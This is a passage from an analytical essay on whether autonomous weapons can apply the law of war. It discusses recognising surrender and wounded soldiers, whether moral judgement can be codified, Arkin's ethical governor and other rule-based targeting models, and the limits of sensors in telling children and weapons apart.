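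Soldiers can also pretend to surrender so that they can attack, which is a form of the war crime of perfidy. Suppose a unit raises its hands, waits for the weapon to turn away and starts shooting again. The next time those soldiers raise their hands, they may be repeating the trick or they may really be surrendering. If the weapon held fire at every surrender signal, soldiers could keep exploiting it, but if it ignored these signals after the first trick, it would kill people who meant them. No list of gestures can distinguish real surrender from fake surrender when the gesture is the same in both cases.

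Yet Sparrow thinks that if humans can recognise surrender, a sophisticated enough machine could in principle do so too, although he expected this to be difficult for perhaps several decades. His paper therefore supports the claim that a list of signals is not enough, but it does not support Purves and colleagues' claim about every future machine.

Wood argues that the weapon does not have to read minds, because the law protects soldiers who *clearly express* the intention to surrender, and it is up to them to make themselves understood. The standard gestures also tend to leave a person unable to fight, since someone who has dropped a rifle and raised both hands cannot shoot. A soldier who waves a white flag and keeps firing is not protected. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and recognise several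 signs of it.

This answer works well for the standard gestures, and it makes Sparrow's list of intentions much less mysterious. It is less convincing for people who cannot make a standard gesture. Protocol I also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, including soldiers whose wounds have left them defenceless. The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get medical help.

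Wood answers that attackers' legal duties depend on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the person in front of him, but the pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench can do neither and has no legal duty to. Wood argues that even if the same standard applies to autonomous weapons, a designer could not reduce the user's duties by giving a weapon worse sensors, because a weapon's limits restrict where the user may deploy it and do not excuse the user. The duty to verify targets, which Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) emphasises, also counts against choosing worse sensors.

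### What the ICRC's example shows

The ICRC goes further than Sparrow. In a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, it says that deciding whether a person is protected involves judgements about status, conduct, intent and causality. It says these judgements cannot be reduced to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" and coded into a target profile.

Its main example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base and loses protection only if the theft is meant to help the enemy. This is an odd example of something that resists rules, because the ICRC states the rule in one sentence. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on motive, which sensors cannot measure. A human sentry who sees someone running off with a crate at night does not know the motive either. The example therefore shows a problem of grounding rather than codifiability. The law also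 has a rule for such uncertainty, the presumption of civilian status.

The cases of surrender and wounds support the ICRC better, because there is no obvious limit to the signs of either. But the ICRC also says that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture, and this claim about what machines can do does not follow from the difficulty of writing formulas.

### How much judgement does the job need?

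MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law are a reason to automate it. The rule of law is supposed to apply the same principles impartially to everyone, but people are biased, get tired, and often fail to work out what their principles imply. Programmers can write a machine's rules at leisure, while colleagues check the work and interest groups comment on it. MacIntosh imagines a government that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to settle old religious scores. Autonomous weapons programmed by the government might win the war without being used for revenge.

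MacIntosh also argues that a machine would not need the whole of moral judgement. People already divide moral labour. Legislators make the law, judges interpret it and the police make arrests. An expert in gathering evidence need not know how to pick a jury, and a private has different responsibilities from a corporal. It may be possible to codify the part of moral judgement that one job requires, even if nobody can codify the whole.

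This is a strong reply to Purves and colleagues, whose premises concern moral judgement in general. It works less well for the person who fires the weapon. If the police arrest the wrong person, a judge can release them, but nobody can correct a soldier's mistake after a fatal shot. On the Afghan mountainside, the lawyers and commanders had already done their part, and on Scharre's reading the soldiers were allowed to shoot a small girl. She was saved because the soldiers used their own judgement.

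MacIntosh distinguishes a *rote* conception of law, as clear rules that people apply literally, from a *deliberation* conception, as a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean. The deliberation conception is close to Hart's doubtful fringe and looks much harder to automate. MacIntosh replies that law only has to be good enough, and illustrates this with two machines. One sets criminal sentences using a human interviewer's score of the offender's remorse from one to ten, with a higher score earning a lighter sentence. The other decides cases by picking one of the parties' interpretations at random and searching earlier judgments for support. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh suggests that its verdicts might look plausible to people who didn't know how it worked, because the law often allows more than one answer.

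In both examples people have already done the difficult part. The interviewer has recognised the remorse, and the parties have narrowed a messy dispute to a few arguable positions. Nobody argues on behalf of a person who appears in a drone's camera. If one defensible reading of the facts would spare that person and another would not, a random choice would be wrong, because the legal presumption of civilian status favours sparing them. MacIntosh accepts that perception is the harder part, and thinks it would be easier to build a machine general than a machine soldier, because the general could get its facts by asking platoon leaders.

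Soldiers also rely on simplified rules. Armies give them rules of engagement, which set out when they may open fire. MacIntosh compares these to professional codes of ethics, which do not describe all of a person's duties but usually lead to defensible actions when followed. Armies do not expect soldiers to have a complete moral theory, but they do rely on soldiers already knowing what a child is and having some idea of when an instruction has stopped making sense. A machine given the same rules may lack that understanding. MacIntosh concedes something similar about law, saying that part of knowing what law is is knowing that one should sometimes break it.

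Still, the soldiers could spare the girl without breaking any law, because the law permitted an attack but did not require one. A sufficiently cautious rule would make a machine hold back too. Wood proposes such a rule for wars in which fighters do not wear uniforms. The autonomous weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that a person was taking a direct part in hostilities. It would check whether the person was carrying a weapon and using it in a way that permits an attack on them, such as by aiming it at friendly troops. It would usually leave alone lookouts and people calling in mortar fire by telephone.

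This rule would have protected the girl with the goats without any concept of childhood or coercion. But the Taliban would still have received her report, and commanders may not want a weapon that ignores every lookout. The rule also would not help McMahan's abducted boy. Once he aimed his rifle at someone, the weapon would treat him exactly like an adult volunteer. The rule avoids the difficult moral concepts by sparing many people whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but it doesn't address whether a person who meets its conditions for attack deserves more restraint.

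A cautious rule is easier to write for some targets than for others. Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to confine autonomous weapons to areas where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat against ships, submarines and tanks. How long the weapon operates also matters. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a crime, because someone checked the target before firing. An underwater drone that hunts for any warship across a wide area is more troubling, because nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

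Sparrow also considers changing the convention so that a machine could follow it. Every military unit could carry a radio beacon that sends an agreed surrender signal, so the machine would only have to check for the signal instead of interpreting behaviour. But militias would not have beacons, and the check would be sufficient only if no other form of surrender counted. A soldier with a broken beacon and both hands in the air would then have no way to surrender to the machine. A designer can always replace a concept with a proxy that can be written as a rule, but the people the concept was meant to protect then have to produce the proxy.

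### Imperfect rules and unwritten ones

If no rulebook can be complete, we need to know how good an incomplete one must be. For surrender, Sparrow describes three possible standards: how well actual soldiers do, how well we may reasonably expect conscientious soldiers to do, and near perfection. People who justify the laws of war by their results should accept a machine that matches actual soldiers, since replacing soldiers with anything better would save lives, but those who think each surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked will ask for a higher standard.

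Philosophical Disquisitions uses invented figures to compare a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. If moral judgement cannot be written down as rules, a machine that only follows written rules will sometimes kill a person whom someone with good judgement would have spared. But as the comparison shows, it will not necessarily kill more such people than soldiers do. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes, and that this could outweigh their objection. They reply with a separate argument, that a killing must also be done for the right reasons.

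The argument also does not show that a weapon needs moral judgement. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, concludes that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Wood would agree that they are not agents but would not see this as an objection to using them, since a rifle is not an agent either and the law places duties on the person who uses it. The argument by Purves and colleagues requires that the weapon itself decides whom to kill.

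The premise that a machine can have moral judgement only if the judgement is codifiable also has a weakness, because a machine could infer its own moral principles from sample cases without anyone writing them down, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out. A trained system still runs on instructions, as every program does, but they specify arithmetic on a very large number of weights and include no rules about moral or legal concepts such as cruelty or surrender.

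"Codifiable" can mean that people can state the rule in words, or only that some calculation gives the right answers. Hart and Dancy give reasons to doubt that people can state the rules. To exclude every future machine, Purves and colleagues must also show that no calculation would work, which is much harder. Dancy's example of the stolen library book is no obstacle to a neural network, where the effect of one feature routinely depends on the others. McDowell argues that a learner who does not share our concern about cruelty could not pick up the concept from examples, which is a more serious challenge to a trained system.

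## How have engineers tried to write down lawful and unlawful killing?

While philosophers argued about whether morality can be codified, a few research teams wrote down rules for lethal force, and some ran them in simulations. Each of their programs computes only some parts of the concept of killing and receives the rest as inputs.

### The parts of a killing

In the plainest sense, killing is causing a death, so even a landslide can kill. People who judge a killing morally also ask about the victim's *status*, meaning whether the dead person was a soldier, a civilian or a prisoner. They ask about the *cause*, meaning whose act led to the death, and they disagree about whether a weapon can ever be the one that acts. They ask about the *intention*, meaning whether the killer aimed at the death, foresaw it as a side effect or didn't expect it at all. And they ask whether there was a *justification*,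 such as self-defence or the military importance of the target.

Suppose a drone destroys an army lorry and kills a man inside. If he was an enemy soldier, the killing was probably an ordinary act of war. If he was a civilian hitching a lift, and the operator foresaw his death but wanted to destroy the ammunition in the back, the legal test is whether the harm was excessive. If the operator wanted to kill a civilian to frighten others, it was a war crime. The command to the weapon could be identical in all three cases, because an instruction to "engage" specifies only a target, not the man's status or the operator's intent. A designer who wants the weapon to treat the cases differently has to supply that information separately.

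### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to write rules for lawful and unlawful killing into a robot's software. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and Arkin hoped that robots could one day behave more humanely than soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the central part of the system, the *ethical governor*, named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor allows it, changes it or blocks it.

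The governor works with two kinds of constraints, both written as short logical statements. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. One prohibition protects cultural property and applies whenever the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. One obligation in the prototype required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

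The governor allows an attack only after these steps:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, it can look for more evidence.
3. Every active prohibition is false. If even one is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot also calls friendly forces to take the person prisoner.
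4. At least one obligation is true. If none is, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. Among the available ways of attacking, there is one whose expected collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance. The governor looks for the one that does the least.

Because of the fourth step, the governor never fires merely because it is permitted to. Even if Scharre is right that the girl with the goats was a lawful target, the robot would not fire on her unless its orders included an obligation that covered her, such as "engage anyone who reports our position". But if a commander wrote that obligation, the governor would have no separate rule against shooting her.

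Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulation loosely modelled on a real event. An unmanned aircraft is patrolling an area where it may attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked zones, and it finds a group of fighters at a funeral in one of these zones. For the test, the control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, including this group. The governor receives statements that the target is an identified enemy group, is inside the zone, and is near a cultural landmark, which is how the programmers had classed the cemetery. The last statement triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the constraint responsible to the human commander.

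Many people would agree with that decision, but probably for a different reason, that the men were burying their dead. The governor has no concept of a funeral. The same prohibition would not have applied if the fighters had buried their comrade by the roadside. It would still have blocked the attack if they had been firing mortars from between the graves, although cultural property can lose its protection when fighters use it for military purposes. The programmers could add a rule about funerals and an exception for mortars, but they would then have to anticipate other cases.

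A second test shows how the governor weighs harm. An enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a way of attacking that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the attack. It compares the expected damage with a table that has five levels of military necessity. The table permits no collateral damage at the lowest level and up to "high" damage at the highest. Its values are hypothetical, but a real system would need a similar table, and whoever filled it in would be deciding how much harm to bystanders is acceptable at each level of military necessity.

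By the time the governor starts to reason, other parts of the system have already supplied:

- whether the person or object is an enemy target, and how certain this is
- whether a person has surrendered or is wounded
- where there are hospitals, cultural landmarks, other civilian buildings and civilians

The commander supplies the target's military importance, and the designers supply figures for how far each weapon's effects reach. The governor then estimates how much harm each possible attack would do. Lawyers and philosophers disagree mostly about the first two items on the list. Once the governor has the statement that a soldier is surrendering, its logic determines what to do about him, but it does not help anyone decide whether he is surrendering.

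Arkin and colleagues openly assume that a robot will be able to tell targets from non-targets and say how sure it is, though they admit that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. They think robots will eventually do it better than people because robots can carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine views from many places. That is a reasonable argument for facts such as where the hospital is or how many people are in the street, but it is weaker where the facts are known and people disagree about how to interpret them. More cameras would not settle whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk, or whether a five-year-old with a radio is taking part in the fighting. In the first long report on the design, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

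### Compassion and guilt

The robot also has no compassion, and Arkin and colleagues accept that some people will consider this a serious fault in a battlefield robot. They reply that the law of war already contains a good deal of compassion. It protects civilians, the wounded and civilian property, so a robot that strictly obeys it in effect acts compassionately. But such a robot's compassion would go no further than the law requires, whereas the soldiers on the Afghan mountainside spared someone whom Scharre believes the law allowed them to kill.

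The team did build a substitute for another moral emotion, a variable called guilt that rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When guilt reaches a set maximum, the robot loses the use of all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission.

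In one simulated mission, the robot bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. The program calculates:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths add 2 points inside the brackets. Exceeding the number of civilian deaths allowed by the target's importance adds 50, and the excess damage to the building adds 25. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance; a more important mission would have a lower factor, and therefore less guilt. The maximum guilt in this scenario is 100, so the robot can carry on with some of its weapons. The death of a soldier on the robot's own side has infinite weight and would disarm it at once.

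Arkin and colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders and do not suggest that the robot feels anything. Still, the structure of the sum reflects a moral view. A civilian death within the allowance adds only one point before scaling, so the robot's "guilt" comes mostly from exceeding the allowance. Human guilt is often different, since a soldier may be haunted for life by a death that the law permitted.

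Human operators can override some of these restrictions if they explicitly accept responsibility and agree to a later review. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. The design therefore relies on someone to answer for the moral judgements in its inputs, even if the robot cannot.

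### Intended and merely foreseen deaths

The governor's approach to civilian deaths comes from the *doctrine of double effect*, which has medieval roots. Under this doctrine, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the person acting foresees that effect but does not intend it. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this required too little of soldiers and proposed a principle of double intention, under which they must also actively try to reduce the harm to civilians. The governor implements Walzer's principle by searching for the least harmful attack. A soldier with the right intention would do the same, but the governor's constraints refer only to things like targets, places and expected damage, not to intentions.

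Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gave intention a symbol of its own. They work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. Their program uses a formal logic in which one can write not only that something is true but also that an agent knows it, believes it, intends it or has a duty to bring it about. An action passes their version of the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

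- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- The good it does exceeds the bad by more than a set margin.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means of achieving the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act at all.

The program checks the first four conditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the fifth for later because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. They still consider it an important part of the doctrine, which people normally apply to situations they would rather not be in. The fifth condition is also the closest to the reluctance Canada's planners expect of soldiers who face children.

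The demonstration uses the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it, which will kill that person.

The program gives each death a value of −1 and sets the margin at 0.5. Doing nothing leads to two deaths (−2), while switching or pushing leads to one (−1). The gain of 1 exceeds the margin, so both actions meet the second condition. Neither is forbidden in itself. The agent intends to save the two people and does not intend anyone's death. The program derives the intention to save them from a duty its programmers wrote in.

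The two actions differ only in whether the one person's death is a means of saving the other two. To test this, the program deletes every statement that mentions the one person and checks whether the other two still survive. With the switch, they do, because the trolley runs down an empty side track. The death is therefore a side effect, and the program permits the action. With the push, deleting the person leaves nothing to stop the trolley, and the other two die. The death is therefore a means of saving them, and the program forbids the action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large experiment in which people's answers to such dilemmas also fitted the doctrine.

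The same test works for the lorry. Suppose destroying the ammunition would save two lives. If we delete the civilian passenger, the ammunition still blows up and the two people are still safe, so his death is a side effect. If the operator instead plans to save two lives by using the passenger's death to frighten other drivers off the road, the plan fails when we delete him, and the program would forbid the attack. The numbers of deaths and lives saved are the same in both cases, so a system that only counted deaths could not distinguish them.

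Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the deletion test "far from perfect". For example, if someone breaks a window with a bat, the test deletes both the bat and the window, leaving nothing to break.

Applying the program to soldiers raises a larger difficulty. The trolley example gives every death the same value, but the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy combatants on purpose. If a combatant's death counts as −1, the program will forbid any attack that aims at it, because the agent would be intending a bad effect. To permit such attacks, a designer could give a combatant's death a value of zero or more, but the program would then represent the victim's status only through that number. Whether it allowed anyone to shoot the girl with the goats on purpose would depend on the value someone had already given her death.

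Alternatively, the designer could describe the intention more narrowly, so that the aim is to stop the lorry and the driver's death is only foreseen. This raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. If the intention is described narrowly enough, almost any death can count as a side effect, including deaths the doctrine was supposed to rule out.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that the values already exist, and accept that they may be very hard for a system to learn. They argue that nobody can work out the other input, intentions, from the values alone. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The two cars do the same thing with the same result, but only the action of the car without that intention satisfies the doctrine.

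Checking a system therefore requires access to its intentions and prohibitions. This is easy for a planning program with an explicit goal, because the goal is the intention, but impossible for a system that shows only its actions. Asking such a system what it intends would mean trusting its answer. The requirement is reasonable, but it makes the method much better suited to rule-based programs than to trained ones, where it is unclear what would count as an intention.

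The 2017 program also treats every outcome as certain, an assumption no soldier can make. *Strength Factors* (2017) added a way of handling uncertainty to this family of logics. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, list other uses of the logic, including several versions of double effect, virtue ethics and *akrasia*, giving in to a temptation to act against one's own principles. Such a logic can evidently express a surprising amount of moral theory, but it is much less clear who should supply the values and how a machine would acquire the intentions.

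### A weapon that can only refuse

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" weapon, one that reasons about everything that is ethically permissible. They think such a machine has too many opportunities to go wrong, and propose a "minimally-just" weapon instead. People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon's only moral function is to replace the ordered attack with a fail-safe action if it unexpectedly detects something protected in the target area, such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender.

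People choose the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and engineers could add the safeguard to an ordinary guided missile. Galliott and Scholz mention a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived. They suggest that a weapon able to recognise the facility or the train might have called off the attack.

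The main attraction of the safeguard is that if the weapon mistakes a pattern of shadows for a red cross, the attack fails, whereas a mistake by a weapon that chooses its own targets may kill someone no human had decided to attack. A failed attack can also lead to deaths, for example if the target was a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, but the safeguard does not select anyone new to attack.

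Refusing to attack marked sites is also the least controversial function of Arkin's governor. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which a US aircraft attacked in 2015. This depends on the drone recognising a red cross or red crescent, which should not be difficult with a large, high-contrast emblem painted on a roof. A hospital without an emblem would have to be identified in the weapon's data some other way.

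*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a version of the emblem that both human eyes and the sensors most common in autonomous weapons could detect. This would make recognition easier, but the people who need protection would have to obtain the signal and keep it working, as with Sparrow's surrender beacons.

Enemies may also abuse the emblem by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that the safeguard blocks an attack only when the protected object is *unexpected*. If the planners already know about the painted cross and have established that it is false, they can program the weapon to treat it as expected, and the attack goes ahead. They could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. This is a sensible answer, but it limits the safeguard to protected objects the planners did not know about. If they wrongly decide that a real hospital is a fake one,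 the weapon will still attack it.

Someone might also fool the software. In one experiment, researchers put marks on a stop sign that looked like ordinary wear, and an image classifier took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. A second team showed similar signs to a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised them as stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that would work from every angle and distance and in every light. One comparison cannot establish that no such trick exists, and they call for more research. They also want the code and training images to be public, so that many people can look for weaknesses and poorer countries can use the system.

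A minimally just weapon leaves nearly all the moral judgement with the people who choose the target and decide what to expect there. Galliott and Scholz regard this as a strength, because the ethical decisions in the machine stay closer to the people responsible for them, and normal military procedures keep the risks under control. This approach also addresses most of Article 36's concern that a list of protected signatures makes everyone else a target, because the planners should already have applied the presumption that a person is a civilian. The concern applies in full if someone adds the same list to a weapon that finds its own targets.

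Such a weapon would not have protected the girl with the goats. She wore no emblem and was not surrendering, so if a commander had chosen her as a target, its rules would not have stopped the attack. A designer could add children to the list of things that stop an attack. That change would be simple, and far fewer people would object to it than to a rule about which children may be attacked, but the weapon would have to be able to recognise a child.

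### Putting numbers on harm and advantage

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) covered much more of the law in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They asked whether a machine could in principle carry out the legal tests that commanders apply before an attack. They started from NATO's targeting procedure, identified the points at which the law requires a test, and wrote each test as a formula. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers explain the legal reasons for the formulas in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, and *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental check of the team's model.

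The model has two parts. One part lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of the others and gives the results scores. It may use trained systems whose workings are hard to explain. The other part applies the legal tests to the scores, and Zurek and colleagues insist that it use explicit rules, so that people can later find out why an attack went ahead. An attack has to pass five tests:

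- *Choice of target*: no other target offers the same military advantage with less expected harm to civilians.
- *Proportionality*: the expected harm is not excessive for the expected advantage.
- *Minimisation*: of all the available attacks, this one has the best ratio of advantage to harm.
- *Goals*: the attack achieves at least what the commander asked for.
- *Treaties*: the attack does not use a forbidden weapon.

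If no attack passes all five, the machine does not attack. If several pass, it ranks them by military advantage.

The tests compare values. Zurek and colleagues treat a value as something an attack can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree, and they express that degree as a number. The two main values are military advantage and the well-being of civilians, and each can combine narrower values, such as ground gained. Many earlier models of reasoning with values recorded only whether an action promoted or harmed a value, so they would treat one broken window and fifty deaths alike.

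The model deals with uncertainty by multiplying the score of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Suppose civilian well-being is scored from 0 to 10, where 10 means nobody is hurt. An afternoon attack on a depot has a 90 per cent chance of hurting nobody (10) and a 10 per cent chance of killing several workers (2), so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. A night attack has only a 1 per cent chance of killing the workers, so its expected score is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. If both attacks offer the same military advantage, only the night attack passes the minimisation test.

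Most people would agree with that choice, but an average can leave out morally important differences. An attack certain to do minor damage to houses might also score 9.2. The model would then treat it as equivalent to the afternoon attack, with its one-in-ten chance of killing several people. Zurek and colleagues also leave out results that have no "reasonable chance" of occurring. If a designer set that limit at 5 per cent, the model would ignore the risk to the workers in the night attack. The law gives no figure for either choice, so the designer would have to make both.

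The proportionality test contains another such figure, a coefficient that marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. The paper's formula seems to have the inequality reversed. It allows an attack if the expected military advantage is *no more than* the coefficient times the civilian score, so a greater advantage would make an attack harder to justify. The paper's description in words is correct. In either version someone has to choose the coefficient, and Zurek and colleagues do not propose a value.

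The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. Zurek and colleagues give the example of an enemy high command that is meeting in either a museum full of art or a hotel full of civilians. Every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but commanders may differ about which building to attack, and few could say exactly how much weight they gave to each additional civilian. A program has to pick one point within the range that the law leaves open. It would also need an answer to Daniel Reisner's question about how many adults equal one child, because a civilian score that ignored age would count a child and an adult equally.

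The team agrees that the main technical and moral challenge is scoring the results, and considers the legal reasoning easier. They suggest that a commander could do the scoring. If a machine does it, its scores could come from a formula that people have written or from training on examples that people have scored. Either way, they argue, human judgement still has an "indirect" influence on the decision. They leave open whether that is enough to count as human control, but hold that the commander remains legally responsible however much the machine does. A commander could also use just one part of the model, for example as an adviser on proportionality, and make the decision personally.

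The argument about indirect influence is right that the numbers come from human judgments. But the people who score the examples are judging other cases, perhaps years earlier, without knowing what the machine will encounter. If none of them considered a small child sent to watch soldiers, the trained system would have to extrapolate, and McDowell's doubt about learners who do not share our concerns applies to that extrapolation. A commander who scores the actual attack can at least notice that the case is strange.

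Researchers supplied the facts for any of these tests that have been run. The US defence research agency DARPA has since started a programme, ASIMOV, to measure how ready autonomous systems are for ethically difficult situations. The model by Zurek and colleagues depends on supplied facts even before its first legal test, when it has to remove every attack aimed at a civilian or at someone who is hors de combat. The team takes this function as "granted", but notes that it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They expect machines to manage easier distinctions soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but consider direct participation in hostilities much harder to recognise. The model would include or exclude the girl with the goats as a possible target at this stage, before comparing any harm with any advantage.

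## Can sensors tell a child from an adult and a weapon from a tool?

The ethical governor and the model by Zurek and colleagues both rely on facts supplied from outside. If a weapon operates alone, most of those facts have to come from its sensors. On the Afghan mountainside, the facts that mattered included whether the figure with the goats was a child and whether she was carrying a weapon.

### What the two words refer to

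The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the grounding problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad asks you to imagine learning Chinese as your first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words, so you would never find out what any word refers to. Harnad proposes tying some basic words directly to things, by learning to sort sensory input into categories, and then defining other words in terms of those. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight after being told that it is a striped horse.

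A trained image classifier makes a connection of the basic kind by linking the label "horse" to the way horses look. This works less well for "child", because a camera can only pick up proxies for age, such as height, gait and face. These change at different speeds in different people, and a boy of 14 may be taller than his mother. People also have trouble judging age by sight, which is why bar staff ask young customers for identification, but a drone cannot ask for it.

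Weapons are even harder to identify, because whether an object is a weapon depends on what it can do and what someone is using it for. A toy gun looks like a weapon but cannot fire a bullet. A shovel or a folded camera tripod is usually harmless, but from far enough away it may look like a rifle. A herder may carry a loaded rifle only to protect his animals. The girl's radio did not look like a gun, but its use led to a gunfight.

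*Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report against autonomous weapons, gives a well-known hypothetical example. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier could understand her fear and their game, but Human Rights Watch worried that a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it. The example illustrates an argument from a book chapter by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who hold that telling fighters from civilians often requires working out what people intend, and that a system without emotions would be bad at this.

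Not all of the problems in this example require emotion to solve. Software might learn to tell small people from large ones, and perhaps plastic guns from steel ones at close range. A designer could also program the weapon not to treat running as an attack. But Wood's cautious rule permits a shot once someone aims a weapon at friendly troops. If one of the children pointed the toy at the soldier, even this rule would permit a shot unless the software recognised the toy or the child.

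People make this mistake too. In 2014, a police officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old boy with a replica pistol. A 911 caller had said that the gun was probably fake and that the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but nobody told the officers.

### From a picture to a yes or no

The thresholds that turn a classifier's scores into decisions should be different for "child" and "armed". Suppose a classifier gives a distant figure a score of 0.3 for "child" and 0.8 for "armed". If both thresholds are 0.5, it labels the figure an armed adult. If the designer instead makes any "child" score above 0.2 stop an attack, the weapon leaves the same figure alone. The choice of threshold determines how many adult fighters the weapon will spare to avoid killing one child. A score of 0.8 also can't be taken to mean that eight in ten such figures are armed unless someone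 has checked this on similar scenes.

The score can be no more reliable than the image it is based on. If each pixel in a drone camera's image covers 2 centimetres of the scene, a 176-centimetre man seen from the side is 88 pixels tall and a 116-centimetre six-year-old girl is 58. That difference is easy to measure if both are standing up. A rifle might be 45 pixels long but only two or three pixels thick for much of its length, and a shovel has similar dimensions. The girl's eyes are two or three pixels apart, so her face is a blur.

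Other conditions remove other things:

- *Angle.* From directly overhead, a camera records the top of a head and a pair of shoulders, and height has to be guessed from a shadow, if there is one.
- *Heat imaging.* A thermal camera works in the dark because it records warmth, but it loses the colours of a uniform and much of the detail in a face. It can also lose a painted red cross, since *A next generation protective emblem* points out that the ordinary emblem shows up only in visible light.
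- *Clothing.* A long, loose coat hides the proportions of the body and any pistol underneath.
- *Cover.* A wall that hides someone's legs takes away the measurement of height, and a rifle barrel sticking up behind it may look like a pole.

Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on European street scenes. The programs did worse on people seen from the side and on people with straight elbows or parallel legs, as someone standing still might have.

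### Age from a face

Software can best estimate age from a clear view of the face, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has good measurements of how accurate those estimates are. It tests software that companies sell mostly for checking the ages of people who buy alcohol or use websites. NIST runs each algorithm on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages are on record: visa and immigration photographs, police mugshots, and webcam pictures from border crossings (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Nearly everyone is looking towards the camera from a short distance, so the results show roughly the best accuracy a weapon could achieve.

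The best algorithm's average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. Errors are smaller on sharper pictures. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quotes an average error of 1.71 years in January 2026 for an algorithm from the British company Yoti, on mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30 with 120 to 199 pixels between the eyes. The border pictures average only 38 pixels between the eyes, according to NIST (2026), and most algorithms are less accurate on them. Even these have more than ten times as many pixels between the eyes as the imaginary drone's picture of the girl.

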